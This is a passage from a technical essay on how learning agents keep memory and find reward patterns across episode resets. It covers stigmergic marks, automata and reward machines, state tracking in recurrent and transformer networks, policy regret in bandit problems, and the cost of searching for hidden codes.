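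Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, in *Learning Policies with External Memory* (1999), trained agents to make marks deliberately, by setting and clearing a bit of external memory that they could then see. They call the approach *stigmergic*, after the way insects' changes to their surroundings prompt further activity. In one task, a cart drives to a loading point and back to an unloading point, but can't see whether it is loaded, and the places in between look the same in both directions. The cart can solve this with one bit. It sets the bit at the unloading point and drives right while it is set, then clears the bit at the loading point and drives left.

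Designers can add such a memory in two ways. They can make setting and clearing a bit separate actions, which takes a step each time, or let the agent change its memory as part of every ordinary action, which takes no extra time but doubles the number of actions with each added bit. Peshkin and colleagues used separate actions and compared two learning algorithms, SARSA and VAPS, over 50 runs of 1,000 trials each. Both usually learned the cart task with five locations. The researchers then added a second loading point, where the cart picked up the wrong load and was punished later. VAPS still came close to the best policy, but SARSA did not. Peshkin and colleagues attribute this to how the algorithms assign blame. SARSA spread the punishment equally over every choice, while VAPS made the largest change to the unlikely choice that had caused it. The cart used its bit within single trials,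 but the same difficulty would arise with marks that have to last from one episode to the next.

Traces of an agent's behaviour can also help it when it has no action for making marks. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) define an *artifact* as an observation that guarantees some different observation came earlier. Their example is a folded page corner, which shows a reader that the page was once unfolded. They prove that any history containing an artifact can be shortened by at least one observation without losing information about what the agent will see next.

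The experiments used agents that acted only on their current view while searching for a goal in a grid of 13 × 13 cells. Each time an agent reached the goal, it went back to the start. With the shortest path drawn on the floor, simple learners with 16 weights per action collected more reward than learners with 64 weights and no path. Without a path, learners needed at least 256 weights to reach the goal. Fixed landmarks also helped some learners. The path results are good evidence that a helpful environment can reduce how much an agent has to learn, but the path was more like a map than a memory because someone else drew it.

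In a further experiment, the agent left a faint trail that gradually faded, somewhat like a chalk line. Agents with 256 weights per action did at least as well with the trail as larger ones did without it, though the evidence at 400 weights was weaker. The agents received a reward only for reaching the goal, but they still benefited from leaving a trail. "Memory" in these experiments means the number of learnable weights, not a record that the agent carries from step to step. The trails showed where the agent had been but not in which direction it had moved, so they would be of limited use in a task that depends on the order of past actions. Written notes can preserve the order, as can the files that some language-model agents leave for later tasks.

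### Weights that change between episodes

Training can carry information across a reset even without a clock or chalk. If training updates the agent after each episode, the agent's probabilities change with its experience, so its presses are no longer independent and the ceilings for fixed policies no longer apply. The agent doesn't necessarily earn more as a result.

In the two-button version of the next-button task, the agent earns a reward whenever it switches buttons. The learner gives each button a value, starting at 0. It always presses the button with the higher value and chooses at random if they tie. Its step size is 1, so after each press it replaces that button's value with the reward it just earned.

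Suppose the last press was A and both values are 0. Half the time the learner presses A again, earns nothing, and is back where it started. The other half of the time it presses B, earns 1, and sets B's value to 1. That makes it press B again in the next episode, which earns nothing and returns both values to 0. So each tie is equally likely to lead to one episode with no reward or two episodes with a total reward of 1. That averages half a reward per 1.5 episodes, or 1/3 per episode. Pressing at random would earn 1/2 per episode, and an agent that remembered its last press would earn 1.

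After each success, the weights show which button the agent pressed last, because only that button has a value of 1. But that value leads the learner to press the button again, which is the one choice that can't earn a reward. With K buttons, the same learner earns 1/(K + 1), which is always less than the 1/K earned by random play. A smaller step size makes the learner do worse because, after the first success, B's value shrinks with every failed press but never reaches 0, so the learner presses B forever.

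Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, found similar lock-in among pairs of competing Q-learning programs that set prices. The programs kept no record of past prices, so only their Q-values carried over from round to round. Without exploration, both programs always end up repeating their actions forever, and they can get stuck at any shared price, including one well above the competitive level. With enough exploration they eventually reach the competitive price, but the time this takes grows extremely fast as they give more weight to future rewards. Before they reach it, they may repeatedly undercut each other and then jump back to higher prices. Changing Q-values can thus produce a cycle of actions without memory of earlier actions, but the cycle comes from the learning rule and need not match a pattern that earns rewards.

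Weights make a useful short-term memory when the near future resembles the recent past. In *Investigating Experience*, Koop (2008) had an agent wander at random around a ring of 20 cells, half black and half white. The agent had to predict the colour of its cell using a single weight, and sometimes looked at the colour. The best fixed weight always gives black a probability of one half, for an average error of 0.69 on a standard measure. A learner that moved its weight sharply towards each new observation cut this to 0.10 when it looked on 80% of steps, and to 0.45 when it looked on 20%. With a very small step size the advantage disappeared, and with too large a step size the learner did worse than the fixed weight. Sutton, Koop and Silver, in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, concluded more generally that a learner that keeps adjusting can beat any that settles on one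 answer, even if the rules of the environment never change.

The alternation task is the opposite case, because the button that has just earned a reward is the wrong one to press next. The learner would alternate perfectly with a different update rule, one that lowered the pressed button's value below the other's regardless of the reward. But someone has to choose that rule, or an outer training loop has to find it by comparing whole runs.

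Chandak and colleagues' method estimates what a candidate policy would have earned in each past episode, fits a curve to these estimates against the episode number, and adjusts the policy to improve the curve's prediction for the next episode. A curve built from sines and cosines can follow a repeating pattern. However, the method assumes that the agent's past actions don't affect how rewards change between episodes, which rules out all three of the small tasks. It also assumes that performance changes smoothly, so it would fit poorly to a button that gives a reward only on every seventh episode.

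For language-model agents, changing the weights during use is still a poor replacement for memory. In *AgentOdyssey*, Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested agents in long text games where they had to learn useful patterns from experience, such as the hour when enemies are strongest. Agents whose weights were fine-tuned as they played suffered from *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new learning overwrites old, although a short-term memory of recent steps helped. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) adds that a fact stored in weights is hard to inspect or delete. Designers can also prevent agents from carrying information between episodes in their weights. In *ReTTT* (2026), an agent adjusts a small set of extra weights while it works, but the system resets both these weights and the agent's explicit memory at the end of each episode.

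## How much must an agent remember, and in what form?

A persistent agent needs only a partial record of its past. In the next-button task, it has to remember just the last button it pressed. Other rules require a longer record or a different kind, and automata theory gives an exact way to find the smallest record that works for a given rule.

### Counting the states

A *finite automaton* has a fixed number of states. Each input moves it to a next state that depends only on the current state and the input. The rule behind a cross-episode reward is often a finite automaton whose inputs are the agent's presses. It gives a reward, possibly zero, for each press.

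We can find out how many states a rule needs by comparing pairs of histories. Two histories can share a state if every series of later presses earns the same rewards after either one. If the code is 2-1-3, the histories 2 and 2-1 need separate states, because pressing 3 next earns a reward only after 2-1. The histories 2 and 3-2 can share a state. Grouping all histories this way gives the smallest automaton that produces the same rewards, a result known as the Myhill–Nerode theorem.

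For K buttons in a circle, the smallest automaton has K states, one for each possible last press (ignoring the moment before the first press). An agent can store the state in log₂ K bits, rounded up, which is two bits for three buttons and four for ten. With ten buttons, an agent with only one bit can alternate between buttons 1 and 2, which earns 1/2 per episode. An agent with two bits can press 1, 2, 3, 4 and start again, which earns 3/4. The best agent with no memory earns 1/4.

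The number of bits doesn't determine what form the memory can take. The simplest form is a *window*, which holds only the last few episodes. A window works for some rules but not for others, however long it is.

| Rule | States | Bits | Window needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next button, ten buttons | 10 | 4 | 1 episode |
| Code of five different buttons | 5 | 3 | 4 episodes |
| Button that pays on every seventh episode | 7 | 3 | No window always works |
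| Button that pays after an odd number of red presses | 2 | 1 | No window always works |

In the last rule, a red button never pays, and a blue one pays if the agent has pressed red an odd number of times so far. The agent needs to remember only one bit, which it flips whenever it presses red. But suppose it can see only its last hundred episodes and pressed red in all of them. It can't tell whether it has pressed red 100 times or 101, so it doesn't know whether blue will pay. *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (Ronca and De Giacomo, 2021) uses a similar rule as its running example. An agent repeatedly crosses a grid two cells wide, starting again from the first column after each crossing. Each column has an enemy in one of its two cells. Each enemy has two settings for how likely it is to be in one cell rather than the other, and whenever the agent hits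 an enemy, all the enemies switch to their other setting. The agent can see its position but has to remember one bit, which carries over from one crossing to the next.

A fixed window of any length can also fail when a button gives a reward on every seventh episode, because the agent may have pressed something else throughout the window. However, an agent that collects every reward always has one among its last seven episodes, so a window of seven is enough until it misses one. A counter that advances every episode works even after a missed reward.

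Windows can also be wasteful. On a machine with ten buttons, there are 10,000 series of four presses, but an agent entering a five-button code has to distinguish only five situations. Brafman and De Giacomo (2019), in *Regular Decision Processes*, point out that models that depend on the last k steps grow exponentially with k and still can't express a rule that depends on something that happened arbitrarily long ago.

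The smallest automaton gives enough memory to predict every reward, but an agent can sometimes act well with less. Suppose a machine with two buttons gives a reward whenever the agent repeats the press it made ten episodes ago. Predicting the rewards requires remembering all of the last ten presses, so the automaton has 1,024 states. But an agent that always presses button 1 gets a reward in every episode from the eleventh on without remembering anything. Similarly, the automaton for the investment task has two states, one for having cooperated in the previous episode and one for having defected, but the best long-run policy takes the same action in both.

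Some reward rules require more memory than any finite automaton has. In Brafman and De Giacomo's example, a robot earns a reward if it has served exactly as many cups of coffee as people have requested. The difference between the two counts can grow without limit, so the robot needs a counter that can grow too. Over a limited run the counter can be small, since ten bits can store any difference up to 1,023.

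### Turning a history-dependent reward into an ordinary one

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the reward is *Markovian*, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the *reward machine* for tasks where the reward also depends on what happened earlier. A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads events in the environment, such as "the agent picked up coffee", and determines the reward. For the task of delivering coffee to an office, it has one state for before the agent has the coffee and another for after, and it rewards the agent for reaching the office only in the second state.

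The agent then treats the environment state and machine state together as its current state. Given this combined state, the reward no longer depends on earlier history, so any standard learning method applies. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives a version for Q-learning, which keeps one table entry for each combination of environment state, machine state and action, and otherwise updates the table as usual.

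In the code task, Q-learning can now pass credit back to the early presses, which it couldn't do with a clock. If the code is 2-1-3, pressing 2 at the start leads to the state "2 entered", which is worth more than "nothing entered". With a discount factor of 0.9, that press is worth 2.99 in discounted reward, while pressing either of the other buttons is worth 2.69.

This works only if both the machine state and the credit carry over from one episode to the next. The published algorithm was written for tasks that fit inside an episode, so it returns the reward machine to its starting state when each episode begins and counts no rewards beyond the episode's end. A designer would have to change both behaviors to use it for a cross-episode reward.

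An agent that knows the reward machine can also learn faster. After each action, it can work out what reward it would have earned from every other machine state and learn from those imaginary experiences too. The next-button task with three buttons has nine combinations of last press and current press, and the agent can learn the rewards of all nine by pressing each button once.

Knowing the machine can remove the need to assign credit across episodes. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a technique called *reward shaping*, which adds rewards for progress without changing which policies are best. Suppose that in the code task each press also earns 0.9 times the value of the new machine state, minus the value of the old one. Pressing 2 at the start then earns an immediate reward of 0, while pressing any other button earns −0.30. An episodic learner that can see the machine state would learn to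 enter the code. But someone must know the rule to calculate these extra rewards.

With reward machines, only the reward depends on history, and the environment's behaviour stays Markovian. Brafman and De Giacomo's *regular decision processes* let both depend on history. In one of their examples, a car is more likely to be damaged on a drive if rain was followed by a freeze and the weather has stayed cold since. The designer writes each such condition as a logical formula about the past, and a standard procedure turns each formula into an automaton. Adding the automata's states to the visible state gives an ordinary Markov decision process. An automaton with |Q| states adds log₂ |Q| yes-or-no variables.

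Brafman and De Giacomo prove that a regular decision process always has an optimal policy that depends on the past only through conditions of this kind, so a finite memory is enough. That memory can be large, because an automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of its formula in the worst case, but in practice the automata are often compact.

### Learning the automaton from experience

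The agent usually has to learn the automaton. L\*, a classical algorithm for this, applies the comparison of histories directly. The learner asks whether particular sequences earn a reward, and it creates a new state whenever two histories it had treated as equivalent lead to different rewards after the same continuation. Once it has a complete automaton, it asks whether that automaton is correct. If not, it receives a sequence that the automaton gets wrong and uses that sequence to revise it.

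*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) answers these questions by having a reinforcement learner try the sequences out. Its simplest environment is close to the code task. An agent repeatedly chooses among several levers, and in one version it earns a reward for pulling lever 1 four times in a row and then lever 3. Ordinary Q-learning settled on a single lever and earned nothing. Given the correct automaton, it found the best policy within 100,000 steps, before the first test. When the agent had to learn the automaton too, L\* did much better than EDSM, which builds a tree of recorded sequences and merges branches that seem compatible.

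In a second environment, a robot picked up fruit and cleaned stains, but its actions often failed. L\* could rarely reproduce the sequences it needed to test, and it made little progress on two of the four reward rules. EDSM did better on those two because it works with the sequences the agent has recorded.

All these patterns lay within single episodes, which lasted 20 steps with the levers and at most 60 with the robot, and the learner started afresh in each episode. Ronca and De Giacomo likewise let the agent stop and restart at any time. They prove that, under this condition, an agent can find a near-optimal policy in a number of steps polynomial in several quantities, including the number of states, the difficulty of reaching them by random actions and the difficulty of telling them apart.

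The end of an episode resets the agent but not the automaton of a cross-episode rule. The agent can still bring some automata to a known state. In the code task with 2-1-3, pressing 3 once always returns the automaton to "nothing entered". With the red and blue buttons, no series of presses leads to the same state from both starting states, but pressing blue shows the agent which state the automaton is in.

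An agent can also collect unlimited data without learning anything about the rule. If it always presses button 1 in the next-button task, it never earns anything, which is also what would happen if the machine were broken. Murjani and Patel (2026) prove a general version of this in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*. If two candidate models give the same probability to everything that can happen under the agent's current policy, no amount of data from that policy changes the odds between them.

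Visiting every state of the automaton isn't enough to prevent this. In Murjani and Patel's example, an agent sees a sign and can then wait or run down a corridor. In one model the far end matches the sign, and in the other it is random. An agent that always waits passes through both memory states of the first model, one for each sign, but never sees any evidence about which model is right, though running down the corridor once would provide some. Their algorithm searches for such untried experiments in time proportional to the product of the two models' sizes, and its results matched an exhaustive check on all 3,700 pairs of models they tried.

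### When is an agent's memory good enough?

An agent can keep track of the past without an explicit automaton. Sinha and colleagues use the term *agent state* for any summary of the past that the agent can update from its previous summary, latest action and latest observation. Examples include a window of recent history and the hidden state of a recurrent network.

An agent state is called an *information state* (unrelated to the information sets of game theory) if it meets two conditions. It must predict the next reward as well as the full history would, and its own next value as well as its own full history would. With an information state, standard methods for planning and Q-learning can find the best policy. A summary that never changes meets the second condition, because its next value is always the same, but it generally can't predict the reward.

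The code task shows why predicting the next reward isn't enough either. For the code 2-1-3, a note recording whether the last two presses were 2-1 would be enough to predict every immediate reward. But an agent that kept only this note couldn't update it after pressing 1, because the note doesn't record whether the previous press was 2.

Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Machines*, ran into a related problem when they learned reward machines for agents that see only part of their surroundings. In one task, pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms, and the agent sees only the room it is in. The smallest machine that reproduces the reward has a single state, because the only rule is that eating a cookie gives a reward of 1. This machine doesn't help the agent find the cookie. Three states are enough for the best policy, which checks one room and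 then the other. Predicting everything the agent might see takes four states: no cookie, a cookie in an unknown room, a cookie in the first room, and a cookie in the second.

Their method therefore searches for the machine that best predicts which events can follow which, and learns a policy on top of it. It did much better than several standard deep-learning agents on the cookie task and two others. Three of those agents had *LSTMs*, a type of recurrent network designed to retain information for a long time, and a fourth could see the last ten observations. All of them beat random play, but none made much progress, even though the comparison used their best results and the new method's median. The last ten observations were enough to summarise everything relevant, but the fourth agent failed to learn how to use them.

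### What neural networks can keep track of

A recurrent network updates the same set of internal numbers at every step, so it has an obvious place to keep a phase. A *transformer*, the design behind most language models, instead computes each output from all the text in its context window. This makes it easy to find the last press but harder to keep a running count.

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues trained networks on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 41 to 500. One task was parity, and another was to report a position on a circle of five places after a series of instructions to step forwards, step backwards or stay. Simple recurrent networks and LSTMs scored 100% on both. The best transformers scored 52.0% on parity, where guessing gives 50%, and 61.9% on the circle, where guessing gives 20%.

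Many newer networks, including *state-space models* such as Mamba, again keep a running state, but they update it linearly, which lets training process a whole sequence in parallel. In the simplest case, the state is a single number, and each input multiplies it by a factor. This number can track parity if a red press multiplies it by −1 and a blue press multiplies it by 1. If the factors must lie between 0 and 1, as in the standard version of Mamba, the number can shrink or stay the same but can't change sign. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, proved that linear networks with only positive factors and limited numerical precision can't track parity over arbitrarily long sequences. When they allowed factors down to −1, Mamba went from chance level to a perfect score on parity.

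Negative factors still aren't enough for a circle of three buttons. Repeatedly multiplying a number by −1 returns it to its starting value after two steps, but no real factor first does so after three. A network can count to three by storing a point in a plane and rotating it a third of a turn at each step, which requires its internal numbers to affect one another. *DeltaProduct* (2025), by Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, allows this by applying several reflections at each step. Two reflections make a rotation, so the network can rotate the point by 1/K of a turn and count around a circle of K buttons.

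The number of bits also doesn't determine how hard a rule is for a network to track. Suppose each button shuffles five hidden cards in its own way, and the reward depends on their current order. There are 120 possible orders, so seven bits are enough, the same as for a circle of 120 buttons. But the effect of a shuffle depends on the ones before it. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) showed that standard state-space models, like transformers, can't track such shuffles over arbitrarily long sequences with a fixed number of layers, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. An ordinary recurrent network can do it with one layer.

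A language-model agent can get around these limits by writing its state down. If it notes "odd" or "even" after each episode, it needs only the latest note and the latest press to write the next one, so a window of one episode is enough for parity. Notes also take less space than transcripts. Lin and colleagues could fit the transcripts of only three episodes per game in the context window, but an agent can copy a one-word note forward indefinitely. But a single wrong note makes every later one wrong too, until a reward reveals the mistake.

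### Having a memory and learning to use it

An agent with a large enough memory of the right form still has to learn to use it. Gorski and Laird (2011), in *Learning to use episodic memory*, tested this in a small world with two wells and a shelter. Only one well contains water at a time, and drinking from it empties it and fills the other. The agent can't see either well from the shelter. When it gets thirsty, it should go to the well it didn't drink from last time. This is the two-button version of the next-button task, set inside a larger world.

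The agents used Q-learning and had an *episodic memory* that automatically stored a snapshot of every moment ("episodic" here refers to remembered events, not to training episodes). They could search this memory with a cue such as "water", and they learned when to search, which cue to use and what to do with the result. Adding five useless cues slowed this learning but didn't prevent it. Without the memory, their rewards stayed low.

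In a harder version, the agent had to recall the last time it was thirsty at the shelter and then step forward from that memory to see what it had done next. It found the best behaviour in 71% of runs. In the other runs, it always went to the same well first. If that well was empty, it searched its memory, returned to the shelter and went to the other well. It ignored what the search had found and used only the fact that it had searched, which gave it one bit of memory.

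Gorski and Laird then replaced the episodic memory with a bit that the agent could set to true or false. When a fixed rule set the bit according to the well the agent had just used, the agent behaved optimally within 500 actions. When the agent had to learn how to set the bit, it failed, even if the rule handled one of the two settings and it had to learn only the other. Gorski and Laird suggest that there were too many possible ways to use the bit, and that an agent that set it wrongly had no other information to help it recover.

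Agents can sometimes learn to control a bit. The cart that Peshkin and colleagues trained usually did, though with different algorithms and a different task. But the episodic memory stored everything automatically, so the agent had to learn only how to read it. Setting a bit earns nothing at the time and helps only if the agent later reads it correctly, so the agent has to learn to write and read together. A button that stays lit is like the episodic memory because it records the press automatically, whereas an agent with a piece of chalk has to learn both to make marks and to use them.

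If the agent's last press is recorded automatically, as in a language model's transcript, the next-button task therefore requires only memory. A recurrent network has to learn what to store, usually by tracing its errors back through earlier steps. If that tracing stops at the episode boundary, nothing trains the network to store a press for use in the next episode.

*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023), by Ni, Ma and colleagues, measures memory and credit assignment separately. A task's memory length is roughly how far back the agent has to look to act well. Its credit assignment length is how many rewards, starting with the current one, the agent has to add up before the best action has the highest total. They varied these lengths in two mazes. In one, a sign at the start of a corridor shows which way to turn at the far end, so a longer corridor requires a longer memory but doesn't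 increase the credit assignment length. In the other, the agent must first walk away from the goal to read the sign, and this detour increases its reward only at the end.

Agents with transformers learned to use observations from 1,500 steps earlier, but the transformers didn't improve long-term credit assignment. Better memory alone therefore did not teach agents to make investments that pay off much later. By the same measure, the next-button task has a credit assignment length of 1, because the current reward is enough to identify the right press. The investment task has a length of 2, and the code 2-1-3 has a length of 3. In both, every reward after the current one comes in a later episode.

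## How hard is it for a learner with memory to discover the pattern?

An agent with enough memory to follow a pattern must still find it, and usually loses reward while searching. Researchers often study this loss with *bandit problems*, named after slot machines. In each round, a learner picks one of K actions, or *arms*, and sees only its reward. A round is like an episode with a single press, so the three small tasks are bandit problems whose rewards also depend on earlier rounds. Below, T is the number of episodes in a run.

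### Two ways to measure regret

*Regret* is the reward a learner lost by not following the best of some set of alternatives. When rewards depend on earlier presses, the size of the loss depends on what we assume about the past. Suppose the learner presses x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and rₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) is its reward in episode t. Its *ordinary regret* against an alternative sequence y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on is the sum over all episodes of

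rₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, yₜ) − rₜ(x₁, …, xₜ).

Its *policy regret* is the sum over all episodes of

rₜ(y₁, …, yₜ) − rₜ(x₁, …, xₜ).

Ordinary regret changes only the learner's current press and keeps its past presses fixed, while policy regret changes the past presses too. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) points out that ordinary regret describes an impossible situation, in which the environment responds to the presses the learner really made while the learner secretly makes different ones.

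In the investment task, ordinary regret favours the wrong action. An agent that always defects has no ordinary regret, because defecting earns more in any one episode if the past is held fixed. But its policy regret is ½ per episode, because it would have earned that much more by cooperating all along. For an agent that always cooperates, the two results are reversed (ignoring the final episode).

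Policy regret also depends on which alternatives the learner is compared with. Much of the research uses only *constant* sequences, which repeat one arm forever. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (Malik, Li and Singh, 2022) shows that this can miss a better strategy, using an example that is essentially the next-button task with two buttons. The learner loses 1 whenever it repeats its last press and nothing when it switches. A learner that always presses the same button loses T − 1 over T presses, but its policy regret against constant sequences is zero because the other constant sequence loses just as much. Its regret against a learner that alternates is T − 1.

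By the formula above, this learner's ordinary regret is T − 1, although Malik and colleagues put it at zero too. With the past held fixed, pressing the other button would have avoided the loss every time. A learner that presses at random has zero ordinary regret on average, because it loses half the time and so would either button if we substituted it into the same random history. Its ordinary regret therefore doesn't show that it could avoid every loss by alternating.

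*Complete policy regret* is policy regret measured against every possible sequence. A learner keeps it low only by earning nearly as much as the best plan, so it's the right measure for cross-episode rewards. If it grows more slowly than T, the number of episodes, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. For example, ignoring constant factors, regret proportional to √T averages 1% of a reward per episode over 10,000 episodes and 0.1% over a million.

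### Patterns that follow a clock

When a clock sets the phase, past presses don't affect the reward, so ordinary regret and policy regret are equal. Constant sequences are still a poor comparison. Oh, Appavoo and Gilbert (2019), in *Periodic Bandits and Wireless Network Selection*, describe a slot machine with two arms, one paying on odd-numbered hours and the other on even-numbered hours. The best fixed arm earns half of the available reward. If K arms take turns, it earns 1/K. A standard algorithm such as EXP3, which is designed to do almost as well as the best fixed arm, can therefore meet its guarantee and still miss most of the reward.

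Oh and colleagues instead compare the learner with the best repeating schedule. A learner that knows the period τ can run τ separate bandit algorithms, one for each phase, and its regret grows in proportion to √(τKT). If it doesn't know the period, it can consider every schedule with a period up to some limit. The existing algorithm EXP4 gives each schedule a weight and presses each button with a probability equal to the share of the total weight held by schedules that recommend it. If a button with probability p earns a reward x, EXP4 multiplies the weight of every schedule that recommended it by exp(γx/(Kp)), where γ is a learning rate. Dividing by p compensates for how rarely the learner tries some buttons.

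The trouble is that three buttons and periods of up to 24 allow more than 400 billion schedules. The new algorithm, Periodic EXP4, presses buttons with exactly the same probabilities but stores only 900 weights, one for each combination of period, phase and button. This works because a schedule's weight is a product with one factor per phase, so the total weight of all schedules with the same period is a product of short sums. The algorithm can compute that total without listing the schedules.

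The algorithm's regret is at most of order √(PKT log K + KT log N), where K is the number of buttons, T is the number of rounds, P is the longest period and N is the number of periods under consideration. The second term arises because the learner doesn't know the period. With three buttons and periods of up to 24, it raises the bound by only about 6%. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case, as Oh and colleagues also prove.

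In simulations, 20 devices shared three wireless networks. Each device chose a network every minute, and the same day repeated 60 times. With Periodic EXP4, the data rate of the worst-off device moved closer to the best achievable as the days went by, whereas with EXP3 it didn't noticeably improve. EXP3 learned faster at first. The total amount of data, which is at its maximum whenever every network has at least one user, was similar with both algorithms, so the gain from Periodic EXP4 was that devices shared the networks more fairly.

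*Flow-Corrected Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Contextual Bandits* (2026) deals with rewards that rise and fall smoothly. Its method reuses observations from the same phase of earlier cycles. The paper reports a test with five arms and ten cycles of 200 rounds, in which the method's total regret was 172, half the 344 of the best competing method. Its regret per cycle fell from about 70 in the first cycle to about 4 in the last, while the other methods levelled off at 30 to 35.

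*Learning Unknown Oscillators From Bandit Feedback* (Jayraj, Goyal and Goyal, 2026) proves that a learner can achieve regret that grows at the √T rate, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing the frequency at which the rewards oscillate. The learner chooses two of four channels in each round. It fits an oscillation to the rewards it has seen and keeps using that fit as long as the possible loss stays within a set limit. On 96 simulated problems, it needed 49 fits, compared with 1,023 for a learner that made a new fit in every round, and its average regret was only 1.5% higher.

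Arms can also change at random rather than on a fixed schedule. *Regret Bounds for Restless Markov Bandits* (Ortner, Ryabko and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of two radio channels that usually alternate between busy and free. The best policy is to switch after finding a channel free and to stay after finding it busy. If the channels are out of step, this policy finds a free channel almost every time, while always using the same channel finds it free half the time. The regret of the paper's algorithm against the best policy grows in proportion to √T, up to logarithmic factors, but the bound also grows exponentially with the number of arms because it contains a product with one factor for each arm.

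### Traps and bounded memory

Arora and colleagues prove that when rewards depend on the learner's own earlier presses, no learner can guarantee in every environment that its policy regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, T. This holds even if the learner is compared only with strategies that repeat one button. Their proof uses a button that the learner has some positive probability p of pressing first. If the learner presses it first, every later episode gives a reward of 0. Otherwise, every later episode gives a reward of 1. On average, the learner gets p(T − 1) less reward than it would have by repeating any other button from the start. Its ordinary regret is zero, because its presses after the first episode don't affect its rewards.

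Memory doesn't help here, because the learner can't redo its first press even if it works out exactly what happened. Randomising reduces the expected loss only to a point, because with K buttons, at least one has a 1/K or greater chance of being pressed first.

Traps like this require the first press to affect rewards forever. Arora and colleagues show how to adapt any ordinary bandit algorithm to environments where rewards depend only on the current press and the m presses before it. They divide the run into blocks of τ episodes, where τ is greater than m. The algorithm picks one button for each block, the learner presses it τ times, and the algorithm then receives the average reward as if the block were a single round. Only rewards in the first m episodes of a block can depend on presses from earlier blocks.

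In the investment task, a learner can discover that cooperation is better by repeating each action for a block of 100 episodes. The first episode of defection after a block of cooperation earns +½, but the other 99 earn −½ each, so the block averages −0.49. The first episode of cooperation after a block of defection earns −1, but the rest earn 0, for an average of −0.01. An algorithm that only compares these averages will learn to cooperate. Most of an action's delayed consequences fall within a long enough block, so the algorithm doesn't need any other way of assigning credit.

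If the original algorithm has ordinary regret R(J) after J rounds, the policy regret of the adapted version is at most τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ. Longer blocks reduce the influence of earlier presses but leave fewer blocks to learn from. For an algorithm with regret of order √J, the best block length is of order T^(1/3), and policy regret grows in proportion to T^(2/3). Over a million episodes, the best blocks are about 100 episodes long and policy regret is about 10,000, compared with an ordinary regret of about 1,000, again ignoring constant factors.

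Dekel, Ding and colleagues proved in *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) that no learner can beat this rate against every environment with bounded memory. According to *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013), such environments can force the same rate even when the learner sees the reward every arm would have given. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for MTS with Bandit Access to Multiple Predictors* (2025) describes a newer learner for this setting that has no fixed blocks and reconsiders its action only when its probabilities change.

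These guarantees compare the learner with constant sequences. They are useless in the next-button task because every constant sequence earns 0, so a learner that never earns anything has no regret.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) considers longer episodes, in which the learner plays against an opponent that responds to the learner's policies from the last m episodes. The learner can keep policy regret growing only in proportion to √T if the opponent follows one fixed rule and responds smoothly to changes in the learner's policy, and if the learner's observations reveal enough about the game's hidden state. The learner again commits to one policy for a stretch of episodes, but it ends the stretch early if the data don't fit the model behind that policy. Policies in this setting can use only the history of the current episode, so the benchmark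 is the best fixed policy of a reset agent. A persistent agent might earn more.

### Searching for a code

Suppose an agent knows that it faces the next-button task with ten buttons but doesn't know their order around the circle. It doesn't have to try the 362,880 possible orders one at a time, because each reward depends on two consecutive presses and there are only 100 possible pairs. A sequence of 101 presses can contain every pair exactly once. An agent that follows this sequence collects ten rewards, learns which button follows which, and can then earn a reward in every later episode.

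In the code task, K buttons and a code of m presses give K^m candidates, or 100,000 for ten buttons and five presses. A sequence of 100,004 presses can cover them all, because each press after the fourth completes a new candidate. On average, the agent finds the code about halfway through. If the agent doesn't know the code's length and tries every code of one press, then every code of two and so on, the shorter codes add only about 11% to the search. Each extra press in the code makes the search ten times longer.

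Memory therefore only halves the expected wait for the first reward, from the 100,000 episodes needed by a reset agent that presses all ten buttons equally often, because the learner can avoid repeating codes that have already failed. Memory helps more after that, since an agent that remembers its last five presses can enter the code again immediately, while the reset agent has to wait until it enters the code by chance again.

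Malik and colleagues prove that no search method avoids this exponential growth. Their example has two buttons and a secret sequence of m − 1 presses, drawn at random. The learner loses 1 in every episode unless its last m − 1 presses match the secret and it then presses button 1. Each episode can test only one of the 2^(m−1) candidates, and a failure rules out only that one. Finding the secret therefore takes about 2^m episodes, up to logarithmic factors. A secret of 20 presses has more than a million candidates. The result holds however much the learner can remember or compute, even if it sees the loss each button would have given.

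The bound assumes that every sequence is equally likely to be the secret. A learner that tries simple sequences first would soon find 1-2-3-4-5 but would take longer to find an irregular code.

The search is also much shorter if the agent can see its progress. Suppose a light shows how many presses of a five-button code the agent has entered correctly. It can then find each button in at most ten tries. Even if it has to re-enter the known part before each try, it needs at most 150 presses.

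Reinforcement learning researchers study the same difference with *combination locks*. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes a version in which the right action leads to the next state in a chain, a wrong one ends the attempt, and only the last state can give a reward. An agent that acts at random has an exponentially small chance of reaching the end, so a learner has to explore strategically. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) hides the states that show whether the agent is still on the right path. The number of attempts needed to guess the whole sequence from scratch then grows exponentially with its length. The code task hides the agent's position in the code in the same way.

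### Rules that are easier to learn

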